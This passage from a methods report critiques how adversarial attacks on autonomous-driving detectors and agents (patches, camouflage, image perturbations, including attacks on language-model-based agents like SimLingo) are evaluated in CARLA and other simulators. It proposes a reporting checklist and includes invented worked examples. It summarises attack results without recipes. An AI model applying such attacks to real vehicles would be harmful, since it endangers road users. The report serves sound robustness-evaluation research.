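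Closed-loop runs are harder to pair than frames because once a patch makes the car brake slightly earlier, the car meets different traffic and its camera records different images. The experimenter therefore has to repeat each route several times, both with and without the attack. Ten runs are common, but a car that never fails in ten runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 26%.

### How tracking hides missed frames

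Driving software usually has a tracker between the detector and the planner. The tracker starts following an object after several detections in a row and stops only after several misses in a row. Wang, Luo and colleagues used settings from Baidu's driving software Apollo, with which the tracker needs four detections to start and six misses to stop.

A weak detector can therefore drive well until someone attacks it. In this invented example, an object is in view for 40 frames, or two seconds at 20 frames per second, and the attack adds 30 percentage points to each detector's miss rate. The misses are independent of each other:

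| Detector | Clean miss rate | Chance of losing the track | Miss rate under attack | Chance of losing the track under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 0.003% | 40% | 9% |
| Weak | 30% | 2% | 60% | 54% |

Both cars would have a clean failure rate close to zero, but the attack looks six times as effective against the weak detector. If the rendering caused the weak detector's extra clean misses, it also caused most of that difference. A driving test should therefore report the miss rate per frame as well as the failure rate per run.

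### Driving on detection rates from a real road

Wang, Luo and colleagues avoided the rendering problem by never showing the detector a rendered frame. Instead, they took the detection rates for each distance from their roadside videos of printed stop signs and used them in SVL, another driving simulator:

1. **Read the sign's true position.** The simulator supplies a perfect detection of the stop sign in every frame.
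2. **Drop some of the detections.** If the real detector missed the printed sign 60% of the time at that distance, the software discards the perfect detection with a probability of 60%.
3. **Drive on what remains.** The surviving detections go to a tracker, then to Apollo's lane-following planner and to standard controllers for speed and steering.
4. **Check where the car stops.** A run counts as a violation if the car passes the stop line.

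The tests covered five combinations of a published attack and a detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs for each combination and speed. No attack caused a violation, not even RP2 on YOLOv2, which had a reported success rate of 71.2% on individual frames, though most of that came from misses that also happened with an ordinary sign.

Wang, Luo and colleagues attribute this to tracking. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. When they attacked YOLOv3 with SIB, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres from it, so the tracker was following the sign before the car had to brake.

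The zero violation rates may not cover every speed for every detector. The paper says that the attacks caused no violations "when the benign performs well", and a later comparison includes only speeds at which the car never overran an ordinary sign, which leaves out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. YOLOv2 finds an ordinary sign in less than a third of frames beyond 15 metres, so a car relying on it could easily overrun the line at 30 mph without any attack. The YOLOv2 result therefore probably comes from the runs at 25 mph.

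Violation rates also depend on how hard the car brakes. In a test at 35 mph, the FTE attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations when the car braked at 6 m/s². At a gentler 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving program. But braking that gently from 35 mph takes about 36 metres, and at around that distance YOLOv5 detects even an ordinary sign in only 25% to 52% of frames. The paper doesn't report a violation rate with an ordinary sign for these settings, so some of the violations might have happened without the attack.

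Wang, Luo and colleagues ran the same test with their redesigned attacks, which target the braking distances. The redesigned RP2 caused violations in all ten runs at 25 mph, up from none. Redesigned FTE on YOLOv5 caused violations in 10%, 80% and 100% of runs at the three speeds. So the test can reveal a dangerous attack, and the earlier zeros aren't just the result of a tracker that never loses an object.

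They also tested a T-shirt that hides pedestrians. With the original version, collisions occurred in 47% of runs on average, and in every run with YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph, the two speeds missing from the YOLOv2 stop-sign results. Without a collision rate for pedestrians in ordinary clothes, we can't tell how many of these collisions the T-shirt caused.

### The trouble with random drops

The main weakness of the method is that the software drops each detection independently, whereas real misses tend to come in streaks.

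At 30 mph and 20 frames per second, a car covers five metres in about seven frames. If the detector has an independent 50% chance of missing the sign in each frame, the chance of six misses in a row is only 2%. If it instead misses the sign in all seven frames on half of the approaches and in none on the rest, the average miss rate is still 50%, but the tracker loses the sign on half of the approaches.

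Random drops can also exaggerate an attack, because they make it harder to start tracking. The chance of four detections in a row in those seven frames is 16% with random drops and 50% with streaks. So the error can go in either direction, depending on whether the tracker has already found the sign.

A simple improvement would be to replay the recorded sequence of hits and misses from the video, matched to the simulated car's position. The experimenter could then use a different video for each run, but would still have to print and film every new pattern before the simulated car could drive towards it, which is the biggest practical drawback.

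Wang, Luo and colleagues also ran one test in which YOLOv2 ran on images from the simulator. It detected a stop sign carrying a version of RP2 in 99% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. On the real road, it had detected an ordinary sign in only 31% of frames at that distance. The cameras differ, so this comparison doesn't measure domain shift, but it suggests that a simulator can also make a detector look much better than it is outdoors.

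### One clean run or ten

Recent CARLA tests vary a lot in how carefully they treat the clean run. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) drove a car towards a stop sign at 85 km/h and braked once the detector's confidence passed a threshold. The detector scored 75% on the ordinary sign. The car stopped about 4 metres before that sign, but about 10 metres past an altered one.

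The paper reports one stopping position for each sign and no failure rate for unaltered signs. At 85 km/h, a car travels 4.3 metres in 0.18 seconds, so the unattacked car would also have passed the ordinary sign if the detector had recognised it a fifth of a second later. The altered sign delayed braking by longer, about 0.6 seconds, but repeated runs would be needed to show how much the braking point varies by chance. The researchers made the patterns in an image editor, based on published attacks, and didn't test a harmless alteration of the sign, so the delay could have come from the change in appearance rather than the attack pattern specifically.

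*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) did much better on both counts. Its attack was meant to make a car stop for pedestrians' T-shirts as if for a stop sign. The researchers attacked SimLingo, a driving agent (a complete program that turns sensor data into driving commands) built around a language model. They chose it because it was the only one of 27 agents tested on ordinary stop signs that stopped properly at a sign and kept driving when there wasn't one.

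They removed the stop sign from an intersection in CARLA's Town07 and put pedestrians there instead. The adversarial patch was an altered picture of a red camellia, a flower they chose because it looks a bit like a stop sign. In the most successful version, two pedestrians each wore half of the picture and walked alongside the car. They ran each condition ten times:

| Shirts of the two walking pedestrians | Runs in which the car stopped | Average number of stop signs reported per run |
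|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 of 10 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary camellia | 3 of 10 | 23.0 |
| Adversarial camellia | 5 of 10 | 22.3 |

The clean failure rate is 10%, and the ordinary flower raises it to 30%. Optimising the flower adds another 20 percentage points, or two runs. If the two flower pictures were equally effective, a difference at least this large would still occur about 65% of the time. Even the difference between the adversarial flower and plain shirts could easily be chance, since one at least that large would occur 14% of the time if the flower had no effect.

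In the last column, SimLingo reported slightly more stop signs with the ordinary flower than with the adversarial one, which casts more doubt on the optimisation. On YOLOv5, the detector used to create the patch, the adversarial flower had succeeded in 33% of tests and the ordinary one in less than 1%. That advantage doesn't seem to have carried over to SimLingo.

SimLingo also reported six stop signs per run when there were no pedestrians and no sign. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues interpret this as general caution near intersections. Even though SimLingo was chosen for its good driving, it had a tendency that the attack could exploit, and only the clean runs revealed it.

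### Driving agents trained in CARLA

Agents trained in CARLA can still drive badly when there is no attack, but an unfamiliar renderer can't be the reason, because they learned from rendered frames. Researchers usually measure these agents by driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but runs one red light scores 70.

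These are clean and attacked results from three recent papers. All the attacks alter the camera images directly, so they aren't physical attacks, but the problem with the baseline is the same:

| Agent | Attack | Measure | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | Blur on every frame | Driving score | 100 | 0.1 |
| InterFuser | Blur on every frame | Driving score | 74.2 | 1.5 |
| InterFuser | Blur on every 11th frame | Driving score | 74.2 | 70.0 |
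| LMDrive | CAD | Driving score | 49.3 | 40.0 |
| SimLingo | AFM | Route completed | 100% | 17.3% |

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested TransFuser and InterFuser on a single 1,130-metre route. InterFuser committed no infractions in its run without an attack, but it drove so slowly and stopped so often that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. It reached the end in 16 of its 18 attacked runs, and in three of those it got a perfect driving score of 100. The driving score alone would suggest that these three attacks improved InterFuser's driving.

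The score also understates the harm in the third row. InterFuser's score fell by only four points, but the attacked car had an infraction penalty of 0.7, the same as for one red light, and the clean car had none. The attacked car made up most of the loss by finishing the route, which the clean car didn't do. It's therefore better to report route completion and infractions separately when the clean car doesn't finish.

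Sahu and colleagues appear to have run each setting once, since many of the scores are exact products of the penalties. With electromagnetic interference on every fourth frame, TransFuser scored 13 at low severity and 100 at high severity. The researchers suggest that the score depends on where the distortion falls in the image during a particular run, but one run per setting isn't enough to separate that effect from chance.

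LMDrive has the weakest baseline. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that its CAD attack lowered the driving score by 19%, averaged over three runs. The clean car already scored only about 49 out of 100, and the attacked car scored about 40. Route completion also fell from 59.3% to 54.6%, a drop smaller than the 6.7-point spread reported for the clean runs. The drop in driving score is larger than the reported spread, so the attack probably had an effect, but three runs in changing traffic aren't much evidence for its exact size.

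SimLingo's baseline is much stronger. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested SimLingo on ten routes from Bench2Drive, a set of driving tasks in CARLA. Without an attack, the car finished every route with no infractions, so failures unrelated to the attack can't explain why the AFM attack stopped it after 17% of the route on average.

In the same experiment, NCF, an attack that changes an image's colours, had the lowest success rate of six attacks on single daytime images, 32%. In the driving test, it kept the car from completing any of the route. Tracking can make an attack less effective in a driving test than on single frames, but NCF was more effective in the driving test. A harmless colour change would be a useful control, because an agent that stays still whenever the colours look odd would fail even without an attacker.

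A more specific attack goal can also reduce the clean failure rate. *Beyond Crash* (2026), which tests SimLingo on Bench2Drive tasks, uses a screen on the attacker's car to lead the victim to a destination the attacker chooses. An unattacked car might crash or get stuck, but it would rarely drive to that destination by accident.

Researchers can also choose routes on which the unattacked car drives well. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports that false data shared between vehicles caused needless braking on 9 of 12 "cruise-clean" roads, which apparently means roads where the unattacked car didn't brake. Wong and colleagues chose two places in CARLA's Town02 where all three of their agents drove without infractions. Their optimised patch stopped the agent TCP in each of three trials, while a random-noise patch didn't.

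A driving test should record the network's output as well as the car's movement, because counting only lane departures can miss a vulnerable network. In Wong and colleagues' steering attacks, the patches changed the direction that TCP's network predicted, but the car stayed in its lane because a rule based on its GPS position overrode the network. When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the car left its lane. The GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in Town02.

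### The same attack on a simulated and a physical car

An early comparison suggests that attacks may succeed more often in a simulator even when the car never leaves the track without an attack. For *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) built simulated copies of an 11-metre indoor track and a 1:16 scale car. They trained each of three steering network designs twice, once on simulator images and once on images from the real track. Each of the six networks then drove 50 laps without an attack in the environment it was trained for, and none left the track.

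They then added an adversarial pattern to the camera images while the car was driving. In separate runs, they used ordinary image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. These are the runs in which the car left the track, including those in which it found its way back:

| Change to the images | Simulated car | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pattern | 32 of 36 (89%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |
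| Ordinary corruption | 197 of 285 (69%) | 206 of 285 (72%) |

Stocco and colleagues suggest that the adversarial pattern worked better in the simulator because its images are clean and predictable, while the variation and noise in real images disrupt the pattern. Ordinary corruptions affected the physical car more, which fits this explanation because it means the car wasn't simply more robust to everything. But the team didn't test the explanation, for example by adding camera noise to the simulator's images.

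Most of the difference also comes from one network design, Chauffeur, which failed in 8 of 12 adversarial runs in the simulator and in none on the physical track. DAVE-2 failed in all 12 in both places. Each network had trained on images from the environment it was tested in, so the result doesn't show how a detector trained on photographs performs on rendered frames. It suggests that attack success rates measured in a simulator may still be too high even when the victim has been adapted to the simulator and never fails there without an attack.

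## What to report, and how to read a paper that reports less

Readers can interpret a simulator success rate only if the paper also gives a few other numbers. Most of them cost the experimenter almost nothing, because the simulator and the detector have already produced them. A minimum report has eight items:

| Item | What to give | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | The exact weights, any fine-tuning or normalisation update, and the frames used for it | Readers may take a result on a privately tuned detector for a result on the public one. |
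| Clean score on photographs | The detection rate on real images of similar cars at similar distances | Readers may blame the simulator for misses that would also happen in photographs, or the reverse. |
| Clean score on rendered frames | The detection rate in the test scenes with no patch or camouflage | Readers may credit the attack with cars that the victim never found. |
| Control and attack on paired frames | The detection rates with a matched random pattern and with the optimised one, plus the numbers of hidden and revealed cars | Readers may credit the optimisation with misses that any loud pattern would cause. |
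| Thresholds | The confidence and IoU thresholds, and how the experimenter chose them | Readers may think that a box has vanished when its score has only dropped from 0.55 to 0.45. |
| Counts by distance | Frames and detections in each distance band, for every version of the car | Readers may mistake distances at which the victim sees nothing for successes of the attack. |
| Success rate formula | What the paper divides by what | Readers may compare one paper's raw miss rate with another's relative drop. |
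| Intervals | A 95% interval based on whole scenes, and the number of scenes | Readers may take a lucky choice of scenes for a difference between attacks. |

Only the photographs require work outside the simulator.

### One test, two victims

Suppose a team tests a patch on 300 CARLA scenes, each on a different stretch of road, with 100 scenes in each of three distance bands. It renders one frame per scene with a clean car, one with the optimised patch and one with a shuffled version of that patch. It runs the test on a public detector with its original weights and on a fine-tuned copy, and optimises a separate patch for each. It also collects 300 photographs of similar cars at similar distances. This is the invented report:

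| Item | Real-trained victim | Simulator-adapted victim |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public COCO weights, unchanged | Same weights, fine-tuned on 2,000 clean frames from other CARLA towns |
| Cars found in photographs | 270 of 300 (90%) | 261 of 300 (87%) |
| Clean cars found in rendered frames | 180 of 300 (60%) | 282 of 300 (94%) |
| Found with shuffled patch | 114 (38%) | 261 (87%) |
| Found with optimised patch | 102 (34%) | 135 (45%) |
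| Hidden and revealed by optimised patch | 90 and 12 | 149 and 2 |
| Confidence and IoU thresholds | 0.5 and 0.5, fixed in advance | 0.5 and 0.5, fixed in advance |
| Under 15 m: clean, shuffled, optimised | 90, 72, 66 | 99, 96, 60 |
| 15–30 m: clean, shuffled, optimised | 60, 33, 28 | 96, 90, 45 |
| 30–50 m: clean, shuffled, optimised | 30, 9, 8 | 87, 75, 30 |
| Success rate, 1 − optimised/clean | 43% (35% to 52%) | 52% (46% to 58%) |
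| Excess effect over shuffled patch | 4 points (−1 to 9) | 42 points (36 to 48) |

A paper that reported only the success rates would make the two victims look about equally vulnerable. By raw miss rate, the real-trained victim would look worse, at 66% against 55%.

The real-trained column suggests that the detector is fragile but provides hardly any evidence about the attack. The detector loses 66 of its 180 detections with the shuffled patch and only 12 more with the optimised patch, a difference that could be chance. Distance doesn't explain why the difference is so small, because it is just as small under 15 metres, where the detector finds 90% of the clean cars. The detector does much better on photographs, so the rendering probably contributes to its fragility.

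In the adapted column, the optimised patch hides far more cars than the shuffled one at every distance, so the optimisation works against this detector in these scenes. Fine-tuning lowered the detector's score on photographs by only three points, so the result is somewhat relevant to real cars, although it doesn't give a success rate for a real road.

The team can't conclude from all the columns that its method defeats the public detector. It also can't conclude that the detector resists the method, because the detector makes so few detections with the shuffled patch that the method has few left to remove.

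### What existing guidance says about the clean baseline

The best-known advice on this kind of evaluation is for people who build defences. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask them to state a threat model of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and then to try as hard as they can to break their own defence. Carlini and colleagues also observe that papers treat the clean baseline differently. Many count an attack only if the model classified the original image correctly, while some count any altered image that the model classifies differently from the original.

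The looser rule, which counts any change in the detector's output as a success, would be bad for simulator tests. If the detector missed a car without camouflage but found it with camouflage, the rule would count that as a successful attack.

Someone who has built an attack should distrust a high success rate and try to reproduce it with a random patch, just as defenders are advised to distrust a low rate because the attack may have been too weak.

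In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) conclude that attack success rates differ too much between papers to compare directly. One attack they review, EBAD, counts as successful when the detector gives the object a chosen wrong label with an IoU above 0.3. For another, ASC, a detection counts as correct if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence passes a detector-specific threshold. Winter and colleagues propose a common benchmark that scores position and class errors separately. It covers digital attacks without patches, so rendering problems don't arise.

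The closest thing to a standard for simulator tests comes from Lian and colleagues, who treat a clean set and a random-noise set as baselines that every attack needs.

### Seven papers checked against the table

This report has already discussed six of the seven papers in this audit. The seventh, *CNCA* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), is separate from the BEVFormer paper. *CNCA* uses a diffusion model to generate more natural-looking vehicle camouflage from prompts such as "yellow black graffiti", and tests it in CARLA on six COCO-trained detectors.

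The entries are based only on what each paper's main text and tables report about the simulator test, so a supplement, a graph or the published code may contain more. "Partly" means the paper gives some of the item, and a dash means the paper reports no success rate, so it needs no formula.

| Paper | Victim | Photographs | Clean frames | Control | Thresholds | Distance | Formula | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
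| Lian and colleagues (PADetBench) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | – | No |
| Nesti and colleagues (CARLA-GeAR) | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | – | Partly |
| Lyu and colleagues (CNCA) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | No |
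| *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues (AdvAD) | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |

Six of the seven papers report the clean score on rendered frames. The items most often missing are the clean score on photographs, the confidence threshold and the intervals.

None of the seven papers reports how well its victim detector performs on photographs comparable to the test scenes. The CNCA paper comes closest, with 96 photographs of a 1:12 scale model car in ordinary paint. YOLOv3 scored an AP50 of 0.705 on the model and 0.712 on the full-size virtual car. The close match is mildly reassuring, but a scale model is a poor substitute for a real car.

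Every paper gives its IoU cut-off or uses a standard measure that implies one, but none gives the confidence score a box needed to count as a detection. AP doesn't need a confidence threshold, but without one the reader can't work out how many cars a driving system would miss.

Nesti and colleagues repeated one patch optimisation ten times with different seeds and show the spread. This captures randomness in the optimisation on a single billboard scene, but not how results vary between scenes. The CNCA paper gives a spread for how natural 45 people found each camouflage, but none for the detection scores.

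Some of the "partly" entries under controls concern pairing, meaning whether the frames with different patterns were otherwise identical. Li and colleagues tested random patterns while the target car was driving, and the CNCA paper includes a random texture, but neither paper says that the frames were paired. AdvAD tests three harmless patches on photographs but none in CARLA, where it shows only example pictures.

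Without a formula for attack success rate, readers can misread the reported figure. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* claims in its abstract an average gain in attack success rate of 13.46% across distances over the best earlier camouflage, RAUCA, but never defines the rate. Its tables give an average AP50 of 15.99 under RAUCA and 2.53 under the new camouflage. The difference is exactly 13.46, so the claimed gain is a difference in AP points. If success means the share of the clean AP that the attack removes, as in PADetBench, the rate rises from 80.6% to 96.9%, a gain of 16.3 points. The choice of definition makes little difference to the ranking here, but a reader who compared the 13.46 with another paper's success rate would be comparing different quantities.

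### Reading an incomplete paper

A reader can often work out part of what a paper leaves out. As before, c is the share of clean frames in which the victim finds the target, and a is the share of attacked frames in which it does.

1. **Find out what the success rate counts.** The formula may be in the text, in a table caption or only in the code. If the rate is a drop in AP, skip to the controls, because it doesn't reveal c and a.
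2. **Recover c and a.** The clean score usually hides in a row called "normal", "benign" or "vanilla". If the success rate is a raw miss rate m, then a = 1 − m. If it is a relative drop r, then a = c × (1 − r).
3. **Compute the bounds on the hidden share.** They run from 1 − a/c to (1 − a)/c, or to 100% if that is smaller.
4. **Look for a control.** It should match the attack in size, position and colour. Compare the attack with the control as well as with the clean car.
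5. **Allow for chance.** With n independent scenes, the 95% margin on the difference between two detection rates is at most about 1.4/√n. That is 31 points for 20 scenes, 14 for 100 and 7 for 400. Pairing usually makes it smaller.
6. **Choose a verdict.** The table below gives the evidence for each.

| Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Attack effect shown | The attack removes more detections than a matched control does, by more than the margin. |
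| Victim fragility shown | The control alone removes a large share of the clean detections. |
| Cannot tell | The clean score or the control is missing, or the difference is within the margin. |

Suppose a paper reports a 70% attack success rate and an 80% clean detection rate. If the 70% is a relative drop in detection, the detection rate under attack, a, is 24%, and the attack hides between 70% and 95% of the cars the detector found without it. If the 70% is a raw miss rate, a is 30%, and the attack hides between 62.5% and 87.5% of those cars.

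If the paper gives no clean score, the reader can work out which clean score would mean the attack had no effect. For a raw miss rate of 70%, that score is 30%, because the detector would then find 30% of cars with or without the attack. With a clean score of 50%, the relative drop would be 40%, and with 90% it would be 67%. Whether a clean score near 30% is believable depends on the scenes. It would be strange for a modern detector looking at a car 10 metres away in daylight, but quite possible at 45 metres in fog.

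The first two verdicts can both be true of one paper. When Li and colleagues tested patches in Town04, for example, the random patch hid most of the cars and the optimised one hid somewhat more. The verdict can also change within a paper. In Town03, their random camouflage had a success rate of 8.7% against YOLOv5 and the DAS camouflage had 91.5%, so the camouflage results show an attack effect and little sign of fragility. PADetBench needs a separate verdict for each detector.

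For the CNCA camouflage, the average AP50 over the six detectors was 0.779 on the car in normal paint, 0.678 with a random texture and 0.495 with the attack. The random texture caused 36% of the total drop. The rest is good evidence of an attack effect in CARLA, although its exact size is uncertain. DAS, an older camouflage in the same test, scored 0.723, so it lowered AP50 less than the random texture did. In the scale-model photographs, YOLOv3's AP50 fell from 0.705 to 0.363, but none of the photographs show a random texture, so we can't tell how much of that fall came from the optimisation.

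When a paper lacks a control, another paper may provide a rough substitute. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* reports no control, but like the CNCA paper, it tests an Audi E-Tron in CARLA against a COCO-trained YOLOv3. In the CNCA paper, a random texture reduced YOLOv3's AP50 by 10%. The gradient-calibration camouflage reduced it by 98%, from 90.2 to 2.2, averaged over camera angles. Random paint is very unlikely to explain a drop that large, so I would attribute it to the attack.

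Controls borrowed from another paper are too rough to judge anything closer than that. Both papers also tested the ACTIVE camouflage on this car and detector, and it removed 34% of the AP50 in one and 64% in the other. The papers used different scenes and applied the texture differently. An attack that removed 30% of the AP in one paper could easily be no better than a random texture that removed 10% in another.

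The verdict on AdvAD's CARLA test is "cannot tell", because the paper shows only example pictures and gives no success rate to analyse. This does not count against the paper's results on photographs, which have proper controls.

A reader can make the opposite mistake and dismiss an attack because the score hardly moved. Nesti and colleagues report that their object detection patches had only a small effect on mAP, although the patches visibly disturbed the detectors' output. They also note that CARLA's labels are often too fine-grained. If the labels include many tiny or half-hidden cars that the detector never finds, losing a few large ones near the billboard may barely change mAP.

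### Should there be a minimum clean score?

A journal or benchmark could refuse simulator results from any victim that detects fewer than, say, 80% of the clean targets. The rule would be easy to check, and it would stop the worst abuse, in which most of the reported successes are cars that the victim had already missed in the clean images. It would also make published averages more useful, because the bounds on the hidden share are at most 25 points apart at a clean rate of 80%, compared with up to 67 points at 60%. Authors would also have to look at their clean frames before running the attack, which some apparently don't do now.

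But a fixed cut-off for the clean score would reject some good tests and accept some bad ones. The fine-tuned detector that Xu and colleagues attacked had a clean AP50 of only 44.8%, so it would probably fail. Their test still shows a clear attack effect, because the attack brought the score close to zero while ordinary pictures hardly changed it. Li and colleagues' YOLOv5 would pass with 99.8%, although a random patch hid most of the cars from it.

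Average clean accuracy can also be high even when the detector does poorly under some test conditions. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, YOLOv3's clean AP50 averages 90.2 over eight camera elevations but is only 45.3 at the steepest, 60 degrees. Averaged over the same elevations, it is 60.4 at 5 metres, lower than at any greater distance tested. The paper attributes the stronger attacks at steep angles to the absence of features such as tyres, which the camouflage doesn't cover. This explanation is plausible, but the absence of those features would also make clean cars harder to detect.

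The number would be hard to choose. An 80% detection rate at a confidence threshold of 0.5, an 80% recall with no threshold and an AP50 of 80 are different standards, as is a segmentation network's mean IoU. Whatever the number, authors who fall just short can drop the foggy scenes or fine-tune for longer to reach it.

The strongest reason to require a minimum detection rate is statistical, but a minimum number of detections would serve that purpose better. If the victim detects m independent targets with the control pattern on them, the 95% margin of error on the share that the attack removes is at most about 1/√m, or 10 percentage points for 100 detections and 20 for 25. A victim that detects 40% of the targets in 250 scenes therefore gives about as precise an estimate as one that detects all of them in 100 scenes. The estimate applies only to the kinds of scene in which that victim detects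 anything, so the counts by distance have to accompany it.

I would require at least 100 independent detections under the control for each condition a paper makes a claim about. I wouldn't set a minimum clean score, but I would treat a score below 80% as a warning. In that case, the paper shouldn't put a raw miss rate in its abstract, and should give the clean score beside any other success rate there.
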